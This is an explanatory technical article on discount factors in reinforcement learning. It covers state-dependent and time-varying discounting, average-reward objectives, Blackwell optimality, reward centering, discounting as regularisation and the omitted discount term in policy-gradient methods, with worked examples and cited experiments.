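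An average discount factor below 1 doesn't always keep the value finite. Suppose the factor is 1.05 in a patient state and 0.93 in an impatient one, and the process spends half its time in each. If the state at each step is independent of the previous ones, the expected product of the factors shrinks by 1 per cent per step. But if the process has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state at each step, long patient periods outweigh the impatient ones, and the expected product eventually grows by about 0.4 per cent per step. A constant stream of rewards then has infinite value.

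With finitely many states, we can check the condition using a matrix whose entries are each transition's probability times its discount factor. Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, requires the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication, to be below 1. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses the same test to prove that repeated updates converge. For a fixed policy and discount factors of at most 1, White's condition also ensures that the spectral radius is below 1.

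Stachurski and Zhang's theorem covers only discount factors that the agent can't influence. It applies to a household whose patience changes with the economy, but not to the robot choosing between the ledge and the corridor.

### Factors that also change with time

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount factor depend on the time step as well as the transition. The environment's rules and rewards can also change over time. A finite task is a special case, because the designer can set the factor to zero after the last step. The Bellman equation still holds because each factor is tied to a particular time step and transition, but the best action in a state can differ from one time step to another.

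Chen and Allen prove that some deterministic policy is optimal. They also prove that versions of value iteration and Q-learning converge, and extend the theory behind two methods that adjust a policy directly. Their discount factors can exceed 1, but the weights along every possible path must sum to less than a common limit. This condition is stricter than eventual discounting, which concerns averages. It excludes Pitis's slipping agent, because the weights grow without limit on the path where the agent never slips. It also excludes White's three-state chain, because an agent that never finishes encounters only factors of 1.

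The experiments used a grid world whose rules change over time. The algorithms found the best paths under several combinations of rewards and discount factors, while ordinary Q-learning failed. Changing only the discount factors also changed which path was best. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning doesn't isolate the effect of varying discount factors, because ordinary Q-learning stores one value for each state and action regardless of the time step. It would struggle in a changing environment even if the best discount factor were constant. Q-learning with a constant discount factor and access to the time step would be a fairer comparison.

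## Whether discounted return is an objective for tasks that never end

A discount factor can be part of an agent's goal under the axioms of Pitis and of Bowling and colleagues. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that it has no place in the goal of a continuing task, which has no natural end and no resets, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. They recommend maximising the average reward per step instead.

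### A choice between two loops

The two objectives can rank the same choices differently, as a small task shows. An agent starts at a junction and forever repeats a choice between two loops, each of which takes two steps and leads back to the junction. The first loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, while the second gives 0 and then 2.

From the junction, always taking the first loop gives a discounted return of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and always taking the second gives 2γ/(1 − γ²). The two returns are equal when γ = 0.5.

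| Measure | First loop | Second loop | Better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.4 | 1.19 | 0.95 | first |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | neither |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | second |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1 | second |

With a gamma of 0.4, the agent earns half as much as it could, for ever. This gamma was a mistake if the designer wanted as much reward as possible over a long life, but the agent is choosing correctly if the designer really values a reward one step away at only 40 per cent of an immediate one.

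### The case against discounting

Naik and colleagues begin by defining the best policy under discounting in the usual way, as one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state.

The agent can't do this in a large task, because there are too many states to list in a table. It instead uses function approximation, in which a neural network or a simpler formula computes the values or actions for all states from a limited number of parameters. Changing the action in one state then changes it in others too. The agent usually can't represent the best policy, so it has to look for the best one it can represent.

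Under the usual definition, there may be no such policy. Suppose an agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, and its network can't distinguish them, so it has to follow the same rule in both. Going left gives a reward of 3 at X and 0 at Y, while going right gives 0 at X and 2 at Y. The table shows the values for a gamma of 0.5.

| Policy | Value at X | Value at Y | Average reward |
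|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |
| Left at X, right at Y | 5.33 | 4.67 | 2.5 |

The policy in the last row is best in both states, but the agent can't represent it. Of the other two, "always left" is better at X and "always right" is better at Y. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a higher chance of going left raises the value at X and lowers the value at Y.

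An optimisation problem needs a single number for each policy, but discounted value is usually defined separately for each state. The average reward is a single number, so it always ranks any two policies. To rank them by discounted value, the designer has to decide how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues consider two natural choices, the states where the agent starts and the states it visits over its lifetime. They reject the start states because an agent in a continuing task may never return to them. If we weight each state by how often the policy visits it, gamma no longer affects the ranking.

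### Why gamma drops out

Let μ(s) be the long-run fraction of time a policy spends in state s, r̄ be the policy's average reward, and J be the average of its discounted values V(s), weighted by μ(s). By the Bellman equation, V(s) is the expected value of r + γV(s′).

Now we average both sides over the states that the policy visits. The left side becomes J, and the average of r is r̄. Since each state the agent visits is also the next state of the step before, the next states occur with the same frequencies μ. The average of V(s′) is therefore J as well, which gives

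J = r̄ + γJ, and so J = r̄/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. In the example with X and Y, where 1 − γ = 0.5, "always left" has an average reward of 1.5 and an average value of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which equals 1.5/0.5. "Always right" has an average reward of 1 and an average value of 2, which equals 1/0.5.

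Sutton and Barto's textbook gives this derivation and explains it by counting. A reward at step 1,000 has a weight of 1 in the return from step 1,000, γ in the return from step 999, γ² in the return from step 998, and so on. Summed over all the returns, each reward has a weight of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues add that the same argument works for other discount functions whose weights have a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic discounting. Hutter's theorem on general discounting also equates discounted value with average reward, but only when both converge over time, whereas in this derivation the value can keep changing from state to state.

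The result seems to conflict with the two-loop task, where an agent with a gamma of 0.4 takes the loop with the lower average reward. The table shows what happens at that gamma.

| Policy | Value at the junction | Value halfway round | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first loop | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Always the second loop | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.67 |

The second loop has the higher average value because the average includes the point halfway round, where the agent is about to receive 2. But the agent chooses at the junction, where the first loop has the higher value. Q-learning and similar algorithms pick the action with the highest value in the current state, so they don't maximise J. Naik and colleagues conclude that in such algorithms the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

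Sutton and Barto conclude that gamma should be a setting of the solution method and not part of the problem. They also warn that, with function approximation, an agent that changes its policy to improve the value of one state may make the policy worse overall. They acknowledge that the same can happen to agents that maximise average reward or the total reward of an episode, so this concern isn't specific to discounting.

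### Choosing a start state

A designer can restore a definite objective by specifying where the agent starts. If it starts at X, "always left" is worth 4 and "always right" is worth 1.33, so "always left" is better. The claim in Naik and colleagues' title therefore applies to the usual state-by-state definition, not to every discounted objective. They object that specifying a start state gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life.

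This matters if the agent runs for a long time, like the agent that took ten immediate rewards and earned nothing forever after.

The preferred policy can also change as the agent moves. If the agent starts at Y, "always right" is better, but one step later it is at X, where "always left" is better. The designer's ranking reverses without any new information, even though the discounting is exponential. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's consistency theorem, because their agents can choose a separate action for every history.

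*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also objects that discounted solutions depend on the initial state distribution, which should not matter in the long run. A start-state objective makes more sense for a robot that repeats the same job from the same position, but that task is nearly episodic.

### Caring about sooner rewards

The designer may also have a real preference for sooner rewards. A business that can invest its earnings at 5 per cent interest would rather receive a payment this year than the same payment next year, even if it expects to trade for ever. Maximising average reward would then be wrong, because it treats a payment in a hundred years like a payment today.

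The averaging derivation doesn't refute this preference, because it gives equal weight to the agent's value at every moment, whereas the business cares about the value now. It shows that discounting is redundant for someone who already treats all times alike, but whether to treat them alike is the point in dispute. The preference also means ranking policies by their value from the present state when the agent can't represent every policy. The drawback is that the preferred policy may change as the present state changes, as it did between X and Y.

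This defence works only if gamma comes from the designer's preferences, and in many experiments it doesn't. Fedus et al. and Moghimi et al. trained their Atari agents with discounting but scored them by the total reward in a game. When researchers judge an agent by its undiscounted reward, gamma is a tool for increasing that reward, and Naik et al. are right to keep it out of the objective. If gamma instead represents a constant chance of termination, discounting gives the correct expected total reward, but only for a task that eventually ends.

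### Losses that don't affect the average

Average reward has the opposite weakness, because rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect it. Suppose two policies both earn 1 per step in the long run, but one earns nothing for the first million steps. Their average rewards are equal. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) calls such criteria underselective, since they can rank a worse policy equal to a better one.

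A designer can break these ties by comparing bias, which is the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its average reward. In this example, the slow policy has a bias of minus one million and the other has zero.

| Rewards | Average reward | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | −3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 0 |

The last two sequences still tie, although the last one delivers a unit of reward one step earlier. In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a series of increasingly fine criteria, starting with average reward and bias. The third criterion breaks the tie in favor of the last sequence. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) uses these criteria to compare learning algorithms.

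These criteria break ties without requiring the designer to choose a gamma, but they still rank policies by average reward first, so no finite loss can outweigh a permanent gain, however small. An agent would give up 1 unit of reward per step for a million steps to gain 0.001 per step afterwards, and would need another billion steps to recover the loss. That is a bad trade for a machine that its owner will replace in a few years. A designer who expects the machine to be replaced could rule out such trades with a discount factor or a fixed lifetime.

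### Blackwell optimality

In 1962 David Blackwell connected the discounted and average-reward objectives. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state for all gammas close enough to 1. Every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward and satisfies all of Veinott's finer criteria.

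The proof relies on such a task having finitely many deterministic stationary policies. For each policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of gamma. Above the largest gamma at which two different ratios are equal, the ranking of the policies no longer changes.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. In the two-loop task, the lowest such threshold is 0.5, the only point where the values of the two loops cross. Both loops are optimal when gamma is exactly 0.5, and the paper notes that earlier work often overlooked the possibility of such ties.

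Blackwell's result supports discounting as a method for getting the highest average reward, since a designer can set gamma above the threshold and use a standard discounted algorithm. The choice of gamma above the threshold doesn't affect which policy is best, so the result doesn't support discounted return as a separate objective.

A restricted set of policies can also have a threshold. In the example with X and Y, "always left" is better in both states once gamma exceeds 2/3. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a threshold exists for finite sets of policies in reasoning tasks that end after a limited number of steps. For a finite collection of such tasks, any gamma above the largest threshold works for all of them, but the proof doesn't establish how large that gamma has to be.

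### How close to 1 gamma must be

The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences. If both loops took N steps, with the first giving a reward of 1 on its first step and the second giving a reward of 2 on its last, the threshold would satisfy γᴺ⁻¹ = 1/2. It is 0.5 for loops of two steps, 0.84 for five, 0.993 for a hundred and 0.9993 for a thousand. An agent that hasn't yet explored the loops can't know which threshold applies.

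Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove the strongest general bounds so far. They consider tasks with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal if

(1 − γ)/γ < 1/(4W Mⁿ⁻¹ C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding the half down. The two-loop task has three states, with W = 2, M = 1 and C = 6, so the bound guarantees that any gamma above 48/49, or about 0.98, is high enough. The true threshold is 0.5. For a task with ten states, rewards between −1 and 1, and probabilities in tenths, the bound requires a gamma within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

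Some tasks need a gamma extremely close to 1. In an example from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or try to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Suppose each attempt starts with a reward of −1 and succeeds only if the agent gets through three stages in a row, each with probability 1/10. An attempt then has a one in a thousand chance of success, and is worthwhile only if gamma is above about 0.999. With nine stages, gamma must differ from 1 by less than about a billionth.

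An agent that maximises average reward keeps trying in both cases, because it will eventually succeed. With nine stages, it loses an expected billion units before it does. The very high threshold therefore reflects how little weight the average-reward objective gives to finite losses, as well as a limitation of discounting.

For tasks without chance events, the bound on gamma is more moderate if the goal is only to maximize average reward. With 100 states and rewards between −1 and 1, maximizing discounted return with any gamma above about 0.9999985 also maximizes average reward. Meeting the finer criteria as well can require a gamma much closer to 1 as the number of states grows, but Allamigeon and colleagues do not determine how close.

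Choosing a gamma high enough for the worst case is rarely practical. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the experience required by some model-free methods grows roughly with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). By that measure, raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 could require a thousand times as much experience. Naik and colleagues write that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as gamma approaches 1.

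Rounding errors also limit how close gamma can be to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* points out that if gamma is too close to 1, a computer may find only a policy with the best average reward or bias and miss the Blackwell-optimal one. With a gamma of 1 − 10⁻⁹, for example, the reward sequences 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 0, 1, 1, … both have values of about a billion but differ by only a billionth. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can't represent the difference.

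### Learning from average reward

Average-reward methods avoid the search for a high enough gamma. The agent estimates its average reward r̄ and a differential value for each state, which is the expected total of its future rewards after subtracting r̄ from each. It corrects both estimates using the error

r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Schwartz proposed the first reinforcement learning algorithm for the average-reward objective in 1993. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) also subtracts the average reward, r̄, from each reward, but does so to improve discounted algorithms. Its temporal-difference error is r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s), which becomes the average-reward error when γ = 1.

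Reward centering helps because a discounted value has a large part that is the same in every state:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + differential value of s + a remainder

The remainder shrinks to zero as gamma approaches 1. The parts are easy to see in the second loop of the two-loop task, where r̄ is 1.

| Gamma | Value at the junction | Value halfway round | Common part | Values after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
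| 0.9 | 9.47 | 10.53 | 10 | −0.53 and 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 99.50 | 100.50 | 100 | −0.50 and 0.50 |

The common part doesn't help the agent choose an action, but without centering the agent still has to learn it. When gamma is 0.99, a 1 per cent error in one of these values is as large as the difference between the states' values.

The agent can estimate r̄ with a running average of its rewards, but this estimates the average reward of the policy it is following. If the agent is learning about a different policy, the estimate may be wrong. In a test on a row of seven states, Naik and colleagues had the agent evaluate a policy with an average reward of 0.25 while following another that moved right more often. The running average settled at about 0.5. An error of k in r̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so this error of 0.25 would shift the values by 25 with a gamma of 0.99. Naik and colleagues came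 much closer to the correct average by updating r̄ with the temporal-difference error, which also updates the values.

They then tested Q-learning on a task where the agent decides which jobs to admit to a group of servers. Admitting a job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, and admitting a low-reward job may leave no server free for a high-reward one. They ran each setting 50 times. The table shows the typical size of the learned values near the end of training.

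| Gamma | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the agent earned less when gamma was close to 1. The centered version did at least as well at every gamma, and over a wide range of settings it kept improving as gamma increased to 1, so the agent could learn this task well without discounting.

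Naik and colleagues also added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward. This doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward in a continuing task, but it greatly changed how well ordinary Q-learning performed, while the centered version was almost unaffected. They found similar benefits from centering in three other small tasks, including one where the agent balances a pendulum.

Centering isn't suitable for episodic tasks, because subtracting a constant from the rewards can change the goal. For example, if an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches an exit, centering turns every reward into 0, so exiting sooner no longer gives a higher return.

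### Deep networks in larger tasks

Researchers have also adapted deep reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise average reward directly. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, and *EVAL* (2025) presents a method based on eigenvectors. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports that several earlier average-reward versions of popular algorithms outperformed their discounted counterparts on simulated robots.

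Wan and colleagues tested five discounted algorithms on 21 continuing tasks made from simulated robots and Atari games. They ran each algorithm ten times per task and measured its average reward. Some of their results show that continuing tasks are difficult for reasons unrelated to gamma. In five robot tasks without resets, they compared ordinary training with training in which the robot occasionally returned to a starting position at random. These resets improved SAC's final performance, measured relative to a random policy, by 150 per cent on a four-legged robot and by 1,384 per cent on a swimming robot.

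The resets helped by freeing robots that had become stuck, such as a humanoid that kept lying on the ground, and by keeping the agent in a smaller part of the environment. Without resets, the swimming robot's recorded angle could drift without limit, so its network kept receiving unfamiliar numbers. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the angle so that a full turn returned it to the same value, SAC's performance improved by 1,027 per cent even without resets. Starting positions can therefore be useful in training even if the designer cares only about long-run reward.

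The choice of objective also affected what the agents learned. In tasks where a robot returns to the start after falling, Wan and colleagues trained some agents on an episodic version and others on a continuing version. The agents trained on the continuing version did better when both groups were scored on it. They fell more often, and were penalized for each fall, but earned higher rewards between falls. An agent trained on the episodic version has more reason to avoid falling, because a fall ends its stream of rewards.

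Reward centering improved all five algorithms. Unlike in the small tasks, their long-term performance still declined as gamma approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering. Wan and colleagues therefore still recommend tuning gamma, particularly in complex tasks. This supports discounting as a training method even when the goal is average reward, but not discounted return as the goal, because they chose the best gamma by the average reward it produced.

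## The discount factor as a training setting

Researchers who train an agent with discounting but score it by average or total reward use two different gammas. The designer uses the evaluation gamma to judge the finished policy, and it equals 1 if all rewards count equally. The training gamma is the one the agent uses to learn or plan. Guo, Hu and Zhang, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, call the training gamma a "fictitious discount factor" when a fixed-length task has no discounting of its own.

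An agent that learns from limited data can learn a better policy, as measured with the evaluation gamma, if it trains with a lower gamma. If the agent knew its environment exactly, the only reason to train with a lower gamma would be to save computation.

### Why a shorter horizon can help

Suppose action A earns 1 point immediately and action B earns nothing. After either action, the agent moves with equal probability to one of two states and stays there forever. One state gives 0.1 points per step and the other gives nothing. A is therefore better by 1 point at any gamma.

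After trying each action once, an agent has a one in four chance of having seen B lead to the rewarding state and A to the other. If it assumes that this always happens, it expects B to bring 0.1 points per step forever. With a gamma of 0.99, that reward is worth 9.9 points, so the agent chooses B. With a gamma of 0.9, it is worth only 0.9 points, so the agent chooses A, which is the better choice even if the designer judges the result with a gamma of 0.99. Choosing A would have been a mistake if B really did always lead to the rewarding state.

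Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare this with overfitting, where a program fits chance patterns in its data that don't recur. They study agents that estimate a model of the environment and follow the best plan for that model. The more policies an agent can choose from, the more likely one is to look good by chance, and they show that gamma controls how many policies the agent can choose from.

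When the rewards are fixed, gamma determines how many policies could be best in some environment. If gamma is 0 and there are no ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Raising gamma never rules out a policy that was possible at a lower gamma. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, a high enough gamma allows at least mᵏ⁻² of the mᵏ possible policies, where k is the number of states and m the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024.

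Jiang and colleagues prove that raising gamma eliminates no candidate policies by slowing the environment down. If each action takes effect with probability 1/9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, an agent with a gamma of 0.9 ranks policies exactly as an agent with a gamma of 0.5 does in the original environment. Any policy that can be best at 0.5 can therefore also be best at 0.9.

### A bound on the loss

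Let γₑ be the evaluation gamma and γ the planning gamma, with γ no higher than γₑ. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has observed the result of each action in each state n times. Its loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of its own policy in the real environment. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

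loss ≤ R[1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √(ln(2kmN/δ)/(2n))

where N is the number of candidate policies at γ. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead than the designer does, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which rises with γ but shrinks as the agent collects data.

The table shows the planning gamma that minimises the bound for ten states and two actions, with γₑ = 0.99, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and N at its maximum of 1,024.

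| Observations of each action in each state | Planning gamma with the lowest bound | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 95.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 84.9 |

No policy can lose more than 100 in this example, so the bound is too loose for choosing gamma. It does explain why the best planning gamma should rise with the amount of data. A second theorem does not assume the agent knows the rewards, and it replaces the number of policies with a more sensitive measure of complexity. In simulations, this measure also rose with gamma.

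### Planning experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and an evaluation gamma of 0.99. The agent estimated each task from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of ten random actions. The best planning gamma averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and rose with the number of runs. The same relation held in almost all individual tasks.

In a related test with known rewards, they also evaluated each policy in the agent's own model, where a higher planning gamma always scored better. In the real environment, performance rose and then fell as gamma increased. An agent therefore can't find the best planning gamma by testing its plans in the model it used to make them.

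To choose gamma, an agent can hold back some of its data, build a second model from it, and use that model to judge plans made with different gammas. Jiang and colleagues did this three times, holding back a different third of the data each time, and chose the gamma with the best average result. None of the fixed gammas 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best for every amount of data, but this method came close to the best of them for each amount. Jiang and colleagues warn that the second model can also favour short-sighted policies when it is built from little data.

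A short horizon can help an agent that can't search thoroughly, even if its simulator is accurate. In RockSample, a standard test where a simulated rover chooses which rocks to examine, an episode can last hundreds of steps. Jiang and colleagues let a planner sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each action and varied how many steps ahead it looked, up to about 20. An intermediate depth earned the most reward in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016) identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

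### Discounting as regularisation

Many agents learn values without a model, and a lower gamma can reduce overfitting in those values too. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that lowering gamma is equivalent to adding a penalty on the square of each estimated value. This is a form of regularisation, which discourages a program from fitting its data too closely.

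The usual update changes the estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Amit and colleagues rewrite this quantity in terms of the evaluation gamma:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s) ], where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

The right side is an ordinary update with the evaluation discount factor γₑ, except that the reward and step size are rescaled and an added term pulls V(s) towards zero. Suppose γ is 0.9, γₑ is 0.99, the reward is 1, and the current estimates are 5 for s and 6 for s′. The left side is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. On the right, the rescaled reward is 1.1 and λ is 0.05, so the bracket is 1.1 + 5.94 − 5 − 0.5 = 1.54. Multiplying by 0.9/0.99 gives 1.4 again.

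A lower gamma regularises a state's value estimate only when that state appears in the data. Rarely visited states therefore get little regularisation and unvisited states get none, although their estimates may be the least reliable. Amit and colleagues predicted that a lower gamma would help less when the data covered the states unevenly, and found this in tests on random four-by-four grids. Lowering gamma helped more in environments where the agent's position depends for a long time on where it started, because a few short runs then cover little of the environment.

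On 1,000 such grids with an evaluation gamma of 0.99, lowering the training gamma made value estimates much more accurate when data was scarce. L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on the size of the parameters, worked about as well. When an agent used its estimates to improve its policy, either method helped, and combining them could help considerably more.

They also trained simulated robots with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for at most 200,000 steps, with 20 random seeds per setting. A gamma of around 0.99 was best with 200,000 steps, but lower values, such as 0.8 on a four-legged robot, were generally better with fewer. L2 regularisation worked better than lowering gamma on some robots and worse on others, so the two methods are not interchangeable when a network estimates the values.

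The robots' scores were undiscounted totals, so their evaluation gamma was 1. The gamma of 0.8 used in training was a setting, not a preference for earlier rewards. Amit and colleagues recommend choosing the training gamma by trial for each task and amount of data.

### The missing gamma in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly, in the direction that should raise its return. If the designer judges an episode by its discounted return from the start, the correct direction is the expected value of

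Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that makes that action more likely. Gamma appears both in the Q-value, where it discounts the rewards that follow step t, and in the outer factor γᵗ, which discounts step t itself for being t steps from the start. With a gamma of 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of 0.7 per cent, so the agent would learn almost nothing from it.

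Most programs omit the outer factor, γᵗ. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and SAC, and found that every one leaves it out. Only one of the original papers mentions the omission. The resulting update doesn't match the gradient of the discounted return, because it gives late decisions too much weight, or the gradient of the undiscounted total, because its discounted Q-values give distant rewards too little weight.

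Nota and Thomas prove that this update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two decisions and earns 1 point at the second if it gets both right. Let p and q be its probabilities of choosing correctly at the first and second decisions. The discounted return is γpq, so its derivative is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. Without the outer factor, the update uses p instead of γp for the derivative with respect to q.

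The two probabilities can be raised from 0 to 1 in either order. Raising p first gains nothing while q is 0, and then raising q gains 1. Raising q first gains nothing while p is 0, and then raising p gains γ. An objective would have the same total gain in either order, so no objective fits these gains unless γ is 1.

This does not always cause harm. In the two-decision example, both gains are positive, so the agent still learns to choose correctly. The outcome is worse in another example from Nota and Thomas. The agent has a gamma of 0, and its network must give action A the same probability in every state.

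| Action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward that follows step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 100 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −100 |

Always choosing A is better at every gamma. When gamma is 0, only the first decision counts if the outer factor is included, and the agent learns to choose A. Without the outer factor, both decisions count equally. A looks better by 2 points at the first step and worse by 4 at the second, so the agent learns to choose B. It then gets the lowest possible discounted return, −1, and the lowest possible total, −99. Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks can produce the same failure with a gamma of 0.99 or higher.

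An October 2026 revision of the paper limits the theorem to the basic update, which uses data from the current policy and adds up the terms over an episode. SAC learns from stored experience, and PPO improves a surrogate objective for each batch of data, so the theorem doesn't cover either full algorithm.

### Restoring the missing factor

Whether leaving out γᵗ is an error depends on what the designer wants to maximize. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) distinguish two cases in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. If the goal is the undiscounted total reward, leaving out γᵗ is correct, and the discounted values are an approximation. If the goal is the discounted return, the update should include γᵗ.

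For the undiscounted goal, they trained PPO on simulated robots with gammas from 0.95 to 1 in the critic, the network that estimates values. The best gamma was always below 1. Distant rewards add noise, but that explained only part of the result. When they gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, performance dropped significantly on four of six robots with a gamma of 1, while the extra samples did little harm with a gamma of 0.99. They conclude that features that work for long horizons are harder for a network to learn.

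For the discounted goal, they restored γᵗ, measured discounted return, and ran each setting 30 times. The theoretically correct version, with γᵗ, did worse than ordinary PPO on 8 of 12 tasks. They attribute this to γᵗ giving almost no weight to late steps, which resemble early ones and so provide useful training data.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ fell below 5 per cent, which is step 299 for a gamma of 0.99. An agent trained on the late steps would then learn the opposite of what it needed early on. The corrected version beat ordinary PPO by a large margin on 10 of 12 tasks. They also built an agent that used late steps only to train the shared part of its network. On the original tasks, this agent beat the corrected version in all eight cases where ordinary PPO had won, and roughly matched PPO in five of them. With reversed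 rewards, it did about as well as the corrected version.

Other corrections are meant to avoid wasting data. Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, call the common practice technically incorrect and warn that it can make learning fail in some environments. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, describe their correction as training an extra network to estimate how much weight each state should have. This is less noisy than multiplying by γᵗ, but the agent must also learn the weights. Another method, by Tosatto and colleagues, learns how the Q-values change with the policy's parameters, so it needs only the states where episodes start.

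According to Wang and colleagues, the uncorrected update still reaches the best policy if the policy has separate parameters for every state and an episode can start in any state. With separate parameters, the update weights affect how fast the agent learns to act well in each state, but not which action is best there. This is consistent with the failure Nota and Thomas described, which depended on two states sharing a parameter.

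Wang and colleagues also calculate which update is faster in the long run for one common kind of table-based policy when each state has a single best action. They divide each state's share of discounted visits under the best policy by its share of ordinary visits, then average these ratios over the states. The uncorrected update is faster if the average is below 1. Suppose one of two states has 90 per cent of the discounted visits and 60 per cent of the ordinary ones. The average of 0.9/0.6 and 0.1/0.4 is 0.875, so after many updates the uncorrected update's remaining error is 12.5 per cent smaller than the corrected update's. If the two sets of shares were swapped, the average would be about 2.33 and the corrected update would be faster.

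For policies with shared parameters, the difference between the two update directions provably shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. In tests on two small grid tasks and a simulated two-link arm, the corrected and uncorrected agents generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the uncorrected agents sometimes learned faster.

### Schedules and automatic tuning

If the best training gamma rises with the amount of data, a designer can start with a low gamma and raise it as the agent learns. Amit and colleagues mention a 1997 version of this idea by Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch. In 2015, Vincent François-Lavet, Raphael Fonteneau and Damien Ernst applied it to a deep Q-network playing Atari games. They started with a gamma of 0.95 and closed 2 per cent of the remaining gap between gamma and 1 after each training period, so gamma reached 0.99 after about 80 periods.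 This significantly reduced the number of learning steps the agent needed.

OpenAI used a similar schedule in 2018 for OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. During one training run, OpenAI raised gamma from 0.998 to 0.9997. A reward's weight then halved after a delay of five minutes of game time, up from 46 seconds. The aim was still to win the match, so raising gamma was a change to how the agents learned.

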